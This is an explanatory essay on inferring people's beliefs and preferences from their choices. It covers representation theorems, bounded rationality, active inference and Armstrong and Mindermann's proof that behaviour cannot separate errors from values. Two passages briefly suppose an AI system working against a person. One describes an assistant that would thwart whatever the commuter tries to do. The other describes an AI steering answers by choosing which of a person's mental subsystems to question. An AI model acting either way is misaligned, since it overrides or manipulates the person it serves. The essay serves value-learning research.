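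Demski's example is an agent that values only love, so every universe without real love has zero utility for it. Its choices may look as if it had never seen the evidence that real love doesn't exist. An observer could conclude that it considers such universes extremely improbable, or that it doesn't care what happens in them.

The two descriptions can differ greatly. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to worlds without love, all with utility 0, and 1/4 each to two worlds with love, with utilities 1 and 3. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.98 and d = 0.02 changes the probabilities to 0.01, 0.25 and 0.74, and the utilities to 0, 1 and about 1.01. The agent's ranking is the same under the new description, but the agent is now described as 99% sure that love is real instead of undecided.

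Readers of *Policy Alignment* questioned whether beliefs and preferences are inseparable. One commenter argued that an AI system that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket for a person, even if the person would object because they don't know that the system knows. The commenter thought that a theory should account for such differences between beliefs and preferences. Wei Dai replied that the answer depends on what probabilities are. If they measure how real each possible world is, an AI system should work out the correct ones for itself, but if they measure how much a person cares about each world, the system may need to learn that person's probabilities.

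*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) drops the assumption that there are complete worlds for a utility function to describe. An agent only needs to evaluate propositions, which Demski finds a more believable account of people. A reviewer of the post agreed that preferences should apply to familiar concepts such as human welfare instead of particles, but thought the framework offered only a hint of a solution. The framework does not specify a language for the propositions or explain how their values change as the agent learns. The reviewer also argued that another theory could solve the problem while keeping utility functions.

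A more basic objection is that preferences may be the wrong basis for defining belief. The philosophers Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems such as Bolker's, which derive probabilities and utilities from preferences, cannot explain what degrees of belief are. If they are right, the commuter can have definite beliefs about traffic that no ranking of news reveals. The transformation then shows only that the observer needs other evidence to identify those beliefs.

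### Gambles

Gambles with stated odds are one source of that evidence. Suppose the observer offers the commuter a choice between arriving on time for certain and a gamble between arriving early and late. Under U, the commuter accepts the gamble if the stated chance of arriving early is above 1/2. Under U′, they accept only if it is above 3/4. The observer can therefore tell which utilities are correct from the chance at which the commuter switches, and can then infer the beliefs from the ranking of news.

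When an agent in Jeffrey's theory considers "early or late", each possibility keeps the probability the agent already gives it. Broome explains that gambles are more informative because they replace that probability with one the observer has chosen. But some of the gambles this method needs are causally impossible, since no coin toss can decide tomorrow's weather or clear a road. The commuter has to imagine such a coin and accept the stated odds.

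In the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, the agent chooses among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every state of the world, so the observer doesn't need to state any odds. For example, the observer could offer the commuter a choice between £10 if they arrive early and £10 if they arrive late. A commuter who thinks arriving early is more likely should take the first bet, and one who thinks the two are equally likely should be indifferent. Samet and Schmeidler also show that if the agent ranks news under a large enough set of acts, and the rankings are consistent with one another, only one probability distribution fits them all. Utility is then fixed apart from its unit and zero point. One consistency condition is that the agent's judgements of which events are more likely don't depend on the act.

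Savage's method assumes that £10 is worth the same to the commuter whether they arrive early or late. But a late commuter may need the money for a taxi. If it is worth twice as much to them when they are late, indifference between the two bets means that they think an early arrival is twice as likely as a late one. More generally, choices among acts depend on the products p(s) · u(x, s), where u(x, s) is the utility of outcome x in state s. If the observer doubles the probability of one state relative to the others and halves all the utilities in that state, every choice stays the same. This change differs from the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, and no number of bets can rule it out unless the observer knows how the value of a prize varies between states.

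Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* tries to close this gap with bets whose payoffs compensate for such differences. For example, a bet could pay the late commuter just enough extra to make up for the inconvenience. The agents also receive signals before choosing, and the axioms let the observer identify the compensating bets from the agents' preferences.

Savage's theory relies on constant acts, which lead to the same outcome in every state. For the commuter, one such act would get them to work early whatever the traffic. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, objects to building a theory on preferences over acts that a reasonable person might regard as impossible. Some related theories need an act that could make a person indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life and a thousand years of peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's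 *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that Gaifman and Liu (2018) obtained essentially Savage's result with only two constant acts, which makes the requirement much less demanding.

The observer also has to guess which outcomes matter to the person, because choices alone cannot reveal this in Savage's framework (Samet and Schmeidler, 2022). The commuter may put the chance of a jam at 50% but drive anyway because they enjoy driving. An observer who assumes that only travel time matters will mistake this preference for a belief that the chance is below one third, the point at which the car and the train take equally long on average.

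### Stated beliefs and responses to evidence

The observer could also ask the commuter whether they think they are more likely to arrive early or late. If the commuter thinks the two are equally likely, then c = 0 and the original pair is correct. If they think an early arrival is three times as likely as a late one, the transformed pair is correct. One exact answer is enough because c is the only free number that affects beliefs. If the commuter says only that an early arrival is "more likely", the observer learns only that c is positive.

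Joyce formalizes this idea by giving the agent two rankings of propositions, one by likelihood and one by preference. With suitable axioms linking the two, the probabilities are unique and the utilities are fixed up to a unit and a zero point. Joyce doesn't see the extra ranking as a sacrifice, because he considers it a mistake to derive the laws of rational belief from those of rational desire. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* likewise lists judgements of comparative probability, along with unbounded utility, as ways to restore uniqueness. An observer who relies on reported judgements must assume that they are the ones that guide people's choices. This assumption can fail, as when a commuter says traffic jams are rare out of loyalty to the car but still leaves half an hour early.

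Bayes' rule alone cannot separate the two pairs of probabilities and utilities. The commenter who raised the lottery example suggested that probabilities change with new information, whereas idealised utilities do not. This is true of both pairs, so it does not provide a test that avoids relying on honest reports. Suppose the commuter learns that they will not arrive on time, and then hears a traffic report that is twice as likely before a late arrival as before an early one. The odds of early against late go from 1:1 to 1:2 under the original pair, and from 3:1 to 3:2 under the transformed pair. The utilities stay fixed in both cases, and the two pairs continue to rank all further news in the same order.

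The observer must also assume that people's beliefs come to match the frequencies they experience, whatever they would like to be true. After 400 trips, of which 100 were early and 100 late, the commuter should then give each about a 25% chance, which rules out the transformed pair. The assumption is reasonable for a daily commute, but much less so for events that a person has rarely experienced or remembers selectively.

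### How this differs from the ambiguity about habit

Another commenter on *Policy Alignment* was surprised that this was almost the same problem as in information-theoretic bounded rationality, where the observer has to separate an action prior from a utility. In both cases, a probability distribution and a utility function can change together without changing the data. However, the distributions describe different things, and the exchanges follow different formulas:

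| | Rational agent | Bounded agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | A ranking of propositions | How often the agent takes each action |
| What trades off against utility | The world belief p | The action prior Q |
| New utility | (aU + b)/(cU + d) | U + (1/α) · log(Q/Q′) |
| Freedom apart from the unit and zero point of utility | One number, c | A whole distribution, Q′ |
| Can the order of preference change? | No | Yes, to any order |
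| Data that help | Gambles, stated beliefs | Choices under different amounts of deliberation |

The ambiguity about habit is more severe than the ambiguity about beliefs. An observer who assumes the wrong action prior may conclude that a commuter who loves cycling hates it, whereas one who assumes the wrong beliefs about the world still ranks every proposition as the commuter does and makes mistakes only when the probabilities change. But the ambiguity about beliefs remains even if the observer has a complete ranking of all possible news, which is far more than anyone can learn from a record of trips.

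Learning the commuter's action prior does not reveal their beliefs, or vice versa. Suppose that comparing ordinary weeks with weeks of careful planning has revealed the action prior, and that driving is better than the train by the equivalent of four minutes. The commuter may think that jams are rare, or may expect a slower trip by car but enjoy driving enough to make up for it. If the observer instead learns by asking that the commuter thinks jams are rare, that alone does not show how much of the driving is habit.

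### A second resource parameter

In the bounded model so far, deliberation changes the agent's action probabilities but leaves its beliefs about the world alone. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, add a second parameter, β, for agents that do not fully trust their beliefs. Such an agent is unsure which model of the world is correct. Write p(θ) for the probability it gives to model θ, and U(x, θ) for the expected utility of action x if θ is correct. When evaluating x, the agent uses the tilted belief

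p̃(θ) ∝ p(θ) · exp(βU(x, θ)).

A negative β makes the agent pessimistic, because it shifts probability towards models in which the action turns out badly. A positive β makes it optimistic. As β approaches 0, the agent simply uses p. This is the choice rule again, with the world belief in place of the action prior and β in place of α. Moving the belief also has a KL cost, and including it gives the action the value

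V(x) = (1/β) · log Σ p(θ) · exp(βU(x, θ)).

The agent then chooses with probability P(x) ∝ Q(x) · exp(αV(x)).

Suppose the commuter has moved house and does not yet know what the new road is like. They give an 80% chance to a fast road, which takes 30 minutes by car, and 20% to a slow one, which takes 60. The train takes 40. Let each ten minutes of travel cost one unit of utility, with α = 1 and an action prior of 0.8 for the car:

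| β | Tilted chance of a slow road | Driving is as good as a certain trip of | Probability of driving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 | 83% | 45.7 minutes | 69% |
| Near 0 | 20% | 36.0 minutes | 86% |
| 1 | 1% | 32.1 minutes | 90% |

Even an observer who knows Q and α can infer only V from the choices. When β = −1, at least two other commuters would drive just as often. One fully trusts their beliefs but gives the slow road a 52% chance, and so expects a trip of 45.7 minutes. The other gives it a 20% chance and trusts that figure, but is risk-averse, with a utility of −exp(m/10) for a trip of m minutes. This commuter would also accept a guaranteed trip of up to 45.7 minutes to avoid the gamble, because V is given by the standard formula for the value of a gamble to someone with this kind of risk aversion. An observer could therefore describe the same behaviour as distrust of a belief, a different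 belief or a dislike of risk, and only the last is a preference.

Gambles with stated odds also help distinguish distrust from risk aversion. In the model of Grau-Moya and colleagues, the agent tilts its beliefs about which model is correct, but not the chances within a model it knows. If both commuters accept published figures that a road takes 60 minutes on 20% of days and 30 on the rest, the distrustful one should treat it as a 36-minute trip, while the risk-averse one should still treat it as a 45.7-minute trip.

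The commuter who simply believes the chance is 52% would also accept the published figures and estimate 36 minutes. To tell this commuter from the distrustful one, the observer can change the stakes on the unfamiliar road. If the slow version took only 40 minutes, the commuter with the 52% belief would expect 35.2 minutes. The distrustful commuter would treat it as a 33.0-minute trip, because their pessimism shrinks when the possible loss is smaller.

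## When preferences are themselves written as probabilities

Gambles and stated beliefs help an observer separate what a person believes from what they want, because beliefs are probabilities and preferences are utilities. Active inference writes both as probabilities, because it treats wanted outcomes as predictions that the brain acts to fulfil. If this theory describes people correctly, a commuter asked how likely they are to be on time may give a forecast, a wish or a mixture of the two.

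### Acting to make predictions come true

Suppose someone predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, but their hand is empty. They can remove the mismatch by giving up the prediction or by picking up the cup. Jan Kulveit, who used this example in a 2024 interview on AXRP, thought most neuroscientists accept that the brain constantly predicts its inputs but are more divided over whether the same mechanism guides action.

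In the versions that deal with planning, the agent gives each action a score called the expected free energy and favours actions with low scores. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, compare four formulas for this score. One of them, for a single action a, is

G(a) = KL( p(o | a) ‖ C(o) ) + Σ p(s | a) · H(s).

Here p(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to observation o after action a, and C(o) is the preference distribution over observations. The KL divergence between them is the risk. The remaining term, the ambiguity, is the average of H(s) over the states the action might lead to, where H(s) is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the observations in state s. C(o) appears only in the risk. In the simplest case, the agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(−G(a)).

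Suppose a commuter's preference distribution assigns probability 0.95 to being at work by nine and 0.05 to being late. The car gets them there on time on 60% of days, the train on 90%, and the bicycle always. Suppose also that each state leads to only one observation, so the ambiguity is zero.

| | Chance of being on time | Expected log preference | Entropy of the outcome | Risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
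| Car | 60% | −1.23 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Train | 90% | −0.35 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Bicycle | 100% | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The train has the lowest risk, although the bicycle is more punctual. This agent tries to match its preference distribution, so it would ideally arrive on time on exactly 95% of days.

### Translating the preference distribution into utilities

Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *The anatomy of choice*, define the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its probability under the preference distribution. With the resource parameter included, the translation is

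log C(o) = α · U(o) + constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities in C add up to 1. With a finite list of outcomes, any finite utilities give a preference distribution in this way. For the commuter, at α = 1, being on time is better than being late by log 19, or 2.94. Putting the translation into the risk gives

−risk = α · (expected utility) + (entropy of the predicted outcome) + constant.

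If the outcome of every action is certain, the entropy and the ambiguity are both zero. The agent then follows the Boltzmann-rational rule, and the translation is exact.

When outcomes are uncertain, the entropy term can change the ranking of the options, as it does for the train and the bicycle. Friston and colleagues interpret this term as an exploration bonus. An agent with a flat preference distribution favors actions that could lead to many different outcomes, while one with a sharply peaked distribution mostly maximizes expected utility.

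The scale of the utilities therefore matters. If all the commuter's utilities double, the preference distribution assigns probability 0.997 to being on time. The bicycle's risk falls to 0.003 and the train's rises to 0.27, so the bicycle becomes the better option. An observer has to know the scale here, but could leave it undetermined in the bounded model.

Ambiguity causes a different problem. Suppose two train lines are each on time on 90% of days. The first works perfectly on 90% of days and breaks down on the rest. The second is always in the same condition, but a random 10% of its trains are late. Both have a risk of 0.02, but the first has zero ambiguity and the second has 0.33. The commuter therefore takes the first line 1.4 times as often, which an observer would mistake for a preference. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* questions why anything except the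 predicted outcomes should influence planning.

The agent may also adjust how consistently it chooses. Friston and colleagues multiply the score by a precision, which affects choices much as α does, except that the agent infers it. With their settings, the precision is 8/(1 + D), where D is the average divergence between what the agent's plans would achieve and what it wants. The precision falls from 8 to 4 as D rises from 0 to 1. Closing the commuter's best road would raise D and make all their choices more random. An observer who compares situations assuming a fixed α would misread the change.

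### Separate inputs or a combined one

In the bounded model, the action prior Q and the utility U are separate inputs, so a new goal changes only U. Active inference instead combines the preference distribution with the agent's model of the world in a single function, then fits beliefs and actions to it. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* points out that researchers have combined the two in different ways and that no first principle determines which way to use.

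The most popular method multiplies an action prior by exp(−G(a)). Choices then reveal only log Q(a) − G(a), so an observer still has to separate habit from preference. Another method multiplies the preference distribution directly into the agent's predictions, which gives

P(a) ∝ Q(a) · Σ p(o | a) · C(o).

With a uniform action prior, the same commuter would choose as follows:

| Choice rule | Car | Train | Bicycle |
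|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected free energy | 22.9% | 39.1% | 38.0% |
| Preferences multiplied into the predictions | 24.6% | 35.8% | 39.6% |
| Bounded model, with U = log C and α = 1 | 15.0% | 36.3% | 48.7% |

An observer who wants to recover C from the trips has to know which rule the commuter follows.

Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, accept that terms like the exploration bonus measure the value of information under certain conditions, but they also interpret them as costs of processing information. The two can look similar in the bounded model. With a uniform action prior, the penalty for deliberation equals a constant minus 1/α times the entropy of the agent's choices, so saving effort has the same effect as a bonus for varied behaviour.

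A commuter who often changes route could be exploring the roads or saving effort by not thinking hard about the choice. Variation from exploring should fade as they get to know the roads, while variation from saving effort should continue until they have more time to think or form a new habit.

### Kulveit's argument that beliefs and values are hardly separable

In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit doubts that beliefs and motivations can be separated, which is a deeper difficulty than the choice of formula. In Kulveit's model of the mind, a motivation such as hunger affects the world only through layers of predictive models, which contain the person's beliefs about food, shops, money and other people. What someone does when hungry therefore depends on all of these beliefs.

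Kulveit gives the example of a person whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering, and who may bring them about because doing so reduces prediction error. Suppose a learner driver's model gives them a 10% chance of passing the test, and they act to match that prediction. They would pass 70% of the time with practice and 10% without. The risk is zero if they skip practice and 1.03 if they practise, so they tend not to practise. An observer who translated the 10% into utilities would conclude that this person prefers failing to passing by a utility difference of log 9, or 2.20.

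Kulveit also argues that extending values beyond the situations where a person's predictive models work is problematic, and that values there may be fundamentally undefined. For example, a commuter's wish to be "at work by nine" relies on a model in which work happens at a place and starts at a time. If their job no longer had either, there might be no fact about what the wish requires. In that case, observing more trips would not help, because there would be no preference to infer.

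The subsystems in Kulveit's account also interact, and a utility function may describe each one better than it describes the whole person. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the sequence of joint outcomes need not maximise any single utility function, even if each player has one. Kulveit therefore expects people to look more consistent in narrow tasks, where one subsystem is in control, than in choices that trade money against friendship or free time. Some preferences may mostly be wishes to have preferences compatible with other people's. An observer would have to work back through the person's simulations of everyone else to infer those preferences.

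### Demski's replies

Abram Demski agreed in the comments that inferring values is a serious problem, but did not agree that active inference creates a new one. Demski had seen several ways to extend predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs, from perception to action. Some had serious problems that did not resemble human irrationality. At least one could reproduce expected-utility planning perfectly, which would make the choice between the frameworks a matter of theoretical taste. The values of a person described by that version would be exactly as hard to infer as those of an expected-utility maximiser, for whom the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation already blurs the distinction between belief and preference.

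Kulveit answered that the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation can change far less and preserves the structure of decisions. This is correct because the transformation never alters the ranking of outcomes, whereas the learner driver's behaviour could make failure look like the goal. But the reply does not address the point about expected-utility planning. If some versions of active inference behave exactly like expected-utility maximisers, the framework alone cannot imply that beliefs and values are inseparable. Kulveit needs to specify a version in which they are inseparable and give evidence that people fit it.

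According to Demski, if a version of active inference predicted specific human biases and researchers then confirmed them, its difficulty with goals could reveal something about people. Otherwise, the difficulty would count against the theory. Demski had looked for supporting evidence but found none that seemed convincing, and thought values were easier to extract from the bounded models.

Kulveit's position was somewhere between the two. It included the following credences:

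| Claim | Kulveit's credence (2018) |
|---|---:|
| Predictive processing is right about perception | 0.95 |
| Active inference is a basic design mechanism of the brain | 0.6 |
| Limited computation is a key ingredient | 0.99 |
| Friston's account of where goals come from is complete | 0.1 |
| Evolution inserted competing, goal-directed parts into this machinery | 0.8 |

If the last claim is read literally, it presupposes active inference, so its credence could not exceed 0.6. Kulveit may have meant 0.8 assuming active inference is right, or may have been thinking of multi-agent theories of the mind more generally. Either way, the argument that action and belief share one mechanism depends mainly on the claim with a credence of 0.6.

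Kulveit's boldest prediction was that people are biased towards actions that prove their models right, even when those actions harm them. Demski also expected this bias, but because being seen to be right is socially useful. To tell the two explanations apart, Demski suggested studying animals that do not live in groups. An experimenter would make an animal briefly believe it was doing worse at a task than it was, then correct the feedback. If the animal then moved back towards the worse position it had believed it was in, that would suggest it was reducing prediction error for its own sake.

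Demski also saw problems with this design. For example, an animal that learns it is doing better than it thought might try less hard.

Human curiosity is evidence against the versions in which agents prefer the familiar. Demski cited work by Ring and Orseau comparing two agents. One seeks accurate predictions and eventually avoids new experiences as far as it can, while the other seeks knowledge and keeps trying new things. Demski thought people were more like the knowledge-seeking agent.

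The disagreement is partly about what it would mean for an AI system if the mind is a collection of subsystems. Demski considered it good news if those subsystems are agents that each have a utility function, because an AI system could then look for a fair division between them. Kulveit worried that an AI system could get almost arbitrary answers from a person by choosing which subsystems respond to its questions.

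### One distribution or two

Whether Kulveit's argument succeeds depends on how a version of the theory represents what a person wants. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum distinguish optimistic predictive processing from preference predictive processing. The optimistic version replaces desires with favourable predictions that the agent doesn't revise. A hungry agent predicts a full stomach and has to find food to make the prediction come true. The preference version represents what the agent expects and what it wants as separate distributions, like p(o | a) and C(o) in the formula for expected free energy.

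Only the optimistic version makes no distinction between belief and desire. A commuter who worked this way would expect to be on time with probability 0.95, and that same expectation would make them leave early. An observer could not separate the two by asking for the commuter's beliefs or offering them bets, because both methods would elicit the same 0.95. In the preference version, the commuter could expect to be on time by car on 60% of days while wanting to be on time on 95%, and a bet at stated odds could reveal the 60%.

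The optimistic version has trouble explaining how people change what they want. Junker and colleagues describe an objection by the philosopher Colin Klein. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" must resist contrary evidence if it is to make a thirsty person drink. Otherwise, a long thirst without water would weaken it. But the person should revise the prediction on learning that the water is contaminated. A purely predictive mind would need a vast number of built-in exceptions to handle such cases, whereas a mind with separate desires can lower the value it places on the water.

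The preference version handles such changes more easily. Junker and colleagues describe an agent that wants to see red but lives in a world where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue but still wants red, so its beliefs and desires change independently. Parr and Friston (2019) likewise note in *Generalised free energy and active inference* that when agents minimise expected free energy, their prior beliefs about outcomes are not part of their model of the world.

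Some researchers still call the preference distribution a belief. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" here means only a probability distribution, and that this one functions as a desire because it guides action and does not have to match the world. Classifying it as a desire is more useful to an observer, who needs to know whether evidence about the roads will change the probability.

Another possible explanation of the learner driver's behaviour in the preference version is that they want to pass but believe practice makes no difference. In that case, showing them pass rates for people who practise could change their behaviour. If they wanted to fail, the figures would give them no reason to practise.

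Some models with a separate preference distribution still let belief and desire influence each other. Junker and colleagues criticise a model by Sajid and colleagues in which the agent learns its preferences from how often it observes each outcome. An agent that happened to eat spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes would come to prefer it, then eat it more and prefer it more strongly. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek the obstacles. For an observer, the preference distribution would then again reflect habit as well as preference.

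The agent's beliefs can also restrict its preferences. Champion and colleagues show that one way of deriving all four formulas for expected free energy allows only preferences that fit the agent's beliefs about how states produce observations. Suppose the commuter believes that no way of getting to work is on time more than 90% of the time, even in the best conditions. This derivation would then rule out a preference distribution that gives 0.95 to being on time. Another derivation is better justified but yields only two of the four formulas.

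Desires can distort beliefs too. In the model of Friston and colleagues, an agent's estimate of the current state favours states in which its plans would work. They call this an optimism bias. Suppose the traffic report leaves the chance of a clear road at 50%, the car is on time only on a clear road, and the commuter is set on driving. At a precision of 1, the commuter's belief in a clear road rises to 95%, because the model multiplies the estimate by the preferred probability of each outcome. A positive β tilts beliefs optimistically in the same form. An observer could detect the bias by asking about the road again on a day when the commuter plans to take the train. Road conditions would then not affect the plan, so the answer should return to 50%.

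### Kulveit's later account

In the interview on AXRP, Kulveit explained preferences as "fixed priors", but called the term an unfortunate choice. For example, evolution fixes the body temperature a person predicts, so someone who is cold can't learn to expect being cold and has to act to get warm. This makes the account similar to the optimistic version.

According to Kulveit, evolution needed to build in only a few simple things, such as food, warmth and perhaps social status, and people learn the rest. Someone learns that they usually wear a jacket outside in cold weather, and this belief leads them to pick up the jacket when they leave, so it becomes something like a goal. People want different things largely because they have had different experiences. Someone who grew up in an unstable place, for example, would have different expectations about risk.

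An observer could still work out why someone takes the jacket. If the weather turned warm, someone who cares only about body temperature should stop taking it once they had learned to expect warmth, while someone who likes the jacket should continue. But many learned goals are much further from anything evolution fixed. Kulveit suggests that even a belief in capitalism might rest partly on wanting shops that sell jackets. In such a case, it would be much harder to design a change in circumstances that isolates the underlying preference.

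Kulveit also predicted that people would do some wishful thinking by default. Someone hoping to see a friend, for example, might mistake a stranger for the friend. In Kulveit's view, trouble telling wishes from expectations could explain many of the biases that psychologists list separately. This claim is easier to test than the general claim that beliefs and values are inseparable. If it is right, stated beliefs are biased but still useful evidence.

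Kulveit moved closer to Demski's position on how active inference relates to other frameworks. Kulveit said that the equations of active inference can be read as reinforcement learning with added terms for information, and that preferring active inference may be a matter of personal taste. Kulveit also compared the unfinished theory to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when it was unclear which formulations were equivalent.

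### Specifying a preference distribution

Even when the preference distribution is separate, someone has to specify it. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, note that earlier research had largely neglected how to do this. They argue that specifying preferences amounts to designing a reward function, since both determine which states the agent pursues. They also cite a proof by Da Costa and colleagues that, with a recursive form of planning, minimising expected free energy maximises reward over a finite number of steps. This supports Demski's claim that some versions of active inference reproduce standard planning.

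Torresan and colleagues tested four preference distributions in a simulated grid of nine squares. The agents started in one corner, and their goal was to reach the opposite one in four moves. Only six of the 256 possible plans did so, and the agents had to learn what their moves did. A hard goal put nearly all the preferred probability on one square, while a soft goal spread it over several squares according to their distance. Some agents also had intermediate goals, with a different preference distribution for each step. Ten agents of each type made 200 attempts each.

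| Preference distribution | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All agents succeeded from the eighth attempt onwards |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after the main learning phase |
| Soft, final goal only | A sharp drop around attempt 50, then at least 60% succeeded on most attempts |
| Hard, final goal only | A similar pattern with a smaller drop, but slightly fewer successes overall |

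The agents with only a final goal sometimes rated failing plans above successful ones. Suppose the preference distribution gives 0.92 to the final corner and 0.01 to each other square. An agent that knows a successful route expects to spend its first three moves on squares it does not want. Each of those moves adds a risk of 4.61, and reaching the corner adds 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where an unfamiliar plan leads, each of the four moves adds a risk of only 1.91, for a total of 7.6. The unfamiliar plan looks better because a spread-out prediction is closer to the preference distribution than a confident prediction of an unwanted square.

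Other parts of the model partly offset this. The agents penalised plans with uncertain consequences when working out which plan they were following. They also chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans in which it came next, so one overrated plan rarely determined what they did. They learned where an unfamiliar plan led by trying it, so its advantage eventually faded.

An observer who saw such an agent try a failing route could easily conclude that it liked the places along the way, when it did not know where the route went. Intermediate goals create the opposite problem, because they make the squares along the way part of the preference distribution. Agents with intermediate goals settled on a single route, while agents with only a final goal discovered all six and learned more about the grid, although both types wanted to reach the same corner. An observer who perfectly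 recovered the preferences of an agent with intermediate goals would still have to work out which squares were only a means of reaching the corner.

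## Allowing for human error of unknown form

The earlier steps assumed that people follow the bounded choice rule. But people also procrastinate, forget, misjudge how long a trip will take and give in to temptation, and nobody has a complete list of such errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's errors from their preferences, however long an observer watches, and argues that favouring simple explanations does not help.

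### Planners and rewards

Suppose a commuter resolves every evening to cycle to work and takes the car every morning. Most people would conclude that the commuter wants to cycle but lacks willpower. Armstrong and Mindermann would write this conclusion as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner. The reward function ranks cycling above driving. The planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains the lack of willpower and everything else about how the commuter decides. A pair is compatible with the commuter's behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given the reward function.

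To set aside any shortage of data, they assume the observer knows the commuter's policy, meaning what the commuter would do in every possible situation. Every reward function still fits this policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the same policy.

Three compatible pairs are especially simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the commuter |
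|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Wants to make the resolution and wants to break it |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Always does what they least want |

All three predict the commuter's behaviour perfectly. An assistant that believed the first would help the commuter carry on as before. One that believed the second would have no reason to do anything, and one that believed the third would try to stop whatever the commuter was about to do.

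Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an assistant could do. Regret is the gap between the best possible result and the result the assistant achieves. Suppose the possible results under some reward R range from 0 to 10 and the assistant achieves 7, so its regret is 3. Under the opposite reward, −R, the best possible result is 0 and the assistant achieves −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets always add up to the full range, so at least one of them is half of it or more. Since every reward is compatible with the human's behaviour, the assistant can never rule out a regret of at least half the maximum possible.

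Watching a perfectly rational agent in more environments can reduce some other ambiguities about its reward, but not this one, because the policy already covers every situation.

### The argument from complexity

Scientists who face many explanations of the same data usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument has three steps:

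1. A short program can turn any compatible pair into the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. A short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. For the second one, it makes a planner that always outputs the policy and attaches a reward of zero.
3. Starting from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is, these two programs lead to a degenerate pair. The degenerate pair can be longer only by the length of the added instructions.

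If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the added instructions take 100, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. A preference for simple explanations therefore ranks the degenerate pairs at or near the top.

Simplicity is also not enough to distinguish a reward from its opposite. Suppose we take the planner and reward that most people would accept, reverse the reward, and add an instruction to the planner that reverses it back. The new pair implies that the commuter hates cycling, but it produces the same behaviour and its description is only slightly longer.

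Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to measures that also count running time, although for two of the three pairs they must assume that the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Asking for a simple planner or a simple reward does not help, because each degenerate pair has one or the other. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not artificial pairs that divide the complexity more evenly.

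The argument so far shows that degenerate pairs are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the pair most people would accept is considerably more complex. Such a pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. After thousands of years of work on human rationality, nobody has found a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

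### Whether Occam's razor is sufficient after all

In an online debate with Armstrong, a critic objected that these reasons show only that the acceptable pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the policy. Human behaviour is complex too. If people have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest description of their behaviour may be "this planner, applied to this reward". Every degenerate pair contains the policy, so the shortest program for a degenerate pair would then contain the acceptable pair plus some extra instructions, and a search from short programs to long ones would find the acceptable pair first.

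Armstrong answered that the acceptable pair also determines how far each of the person's actions falls short of what would be best for them. This shortfall varies between situations in complicated ways, whereas under each degenerate pair it is the same everywhere. A program for the acceptable pair must therefore contain enough information to produce both the policy and the shortfalls. It is longer than a program for the policy alone unless the shortfalls can be calculated simply from the policy, and nobody has found a simple way to do that.

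People's failure to find the planner and the reward is weak evidence that no short program could find them, because a short program can take impossibly long to run. Given the policy and the length of its shortest program, a few lines of code could try every program of that length until one reproduced the policy. If the critic is right, that program would contain the planner and the reward, but nobody could run the search.

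Even if the critic is right, that would not help much, because the degenerate pairs would be longer than the acceptable one by only a few instructions. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, a ten-bit difference favours the acceptable pair by about 1,000 to 1. But rewriting everything in another programming language can change the lengths by more than ten bits, and there is no agreed way to choose the language. The observer would also have to recognise which part of the program was the reward.

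Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this last difficulty with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens could beat, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and be trusting the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could see Alice's reasoning could tell which one she has, but only if they knew which parts of it represented the cards, Bob and winning.

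The observer therefore needs assumptions about the planner or the reward that no behaviour can confirm, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. People often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so they must share such assumptions. *What are biases anyway* points out that if a person's preferences are whatever remains after removing their biases, then defining a bias as a failure to satisfy those preferences is circular.

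### The bounded model as a normative assumption

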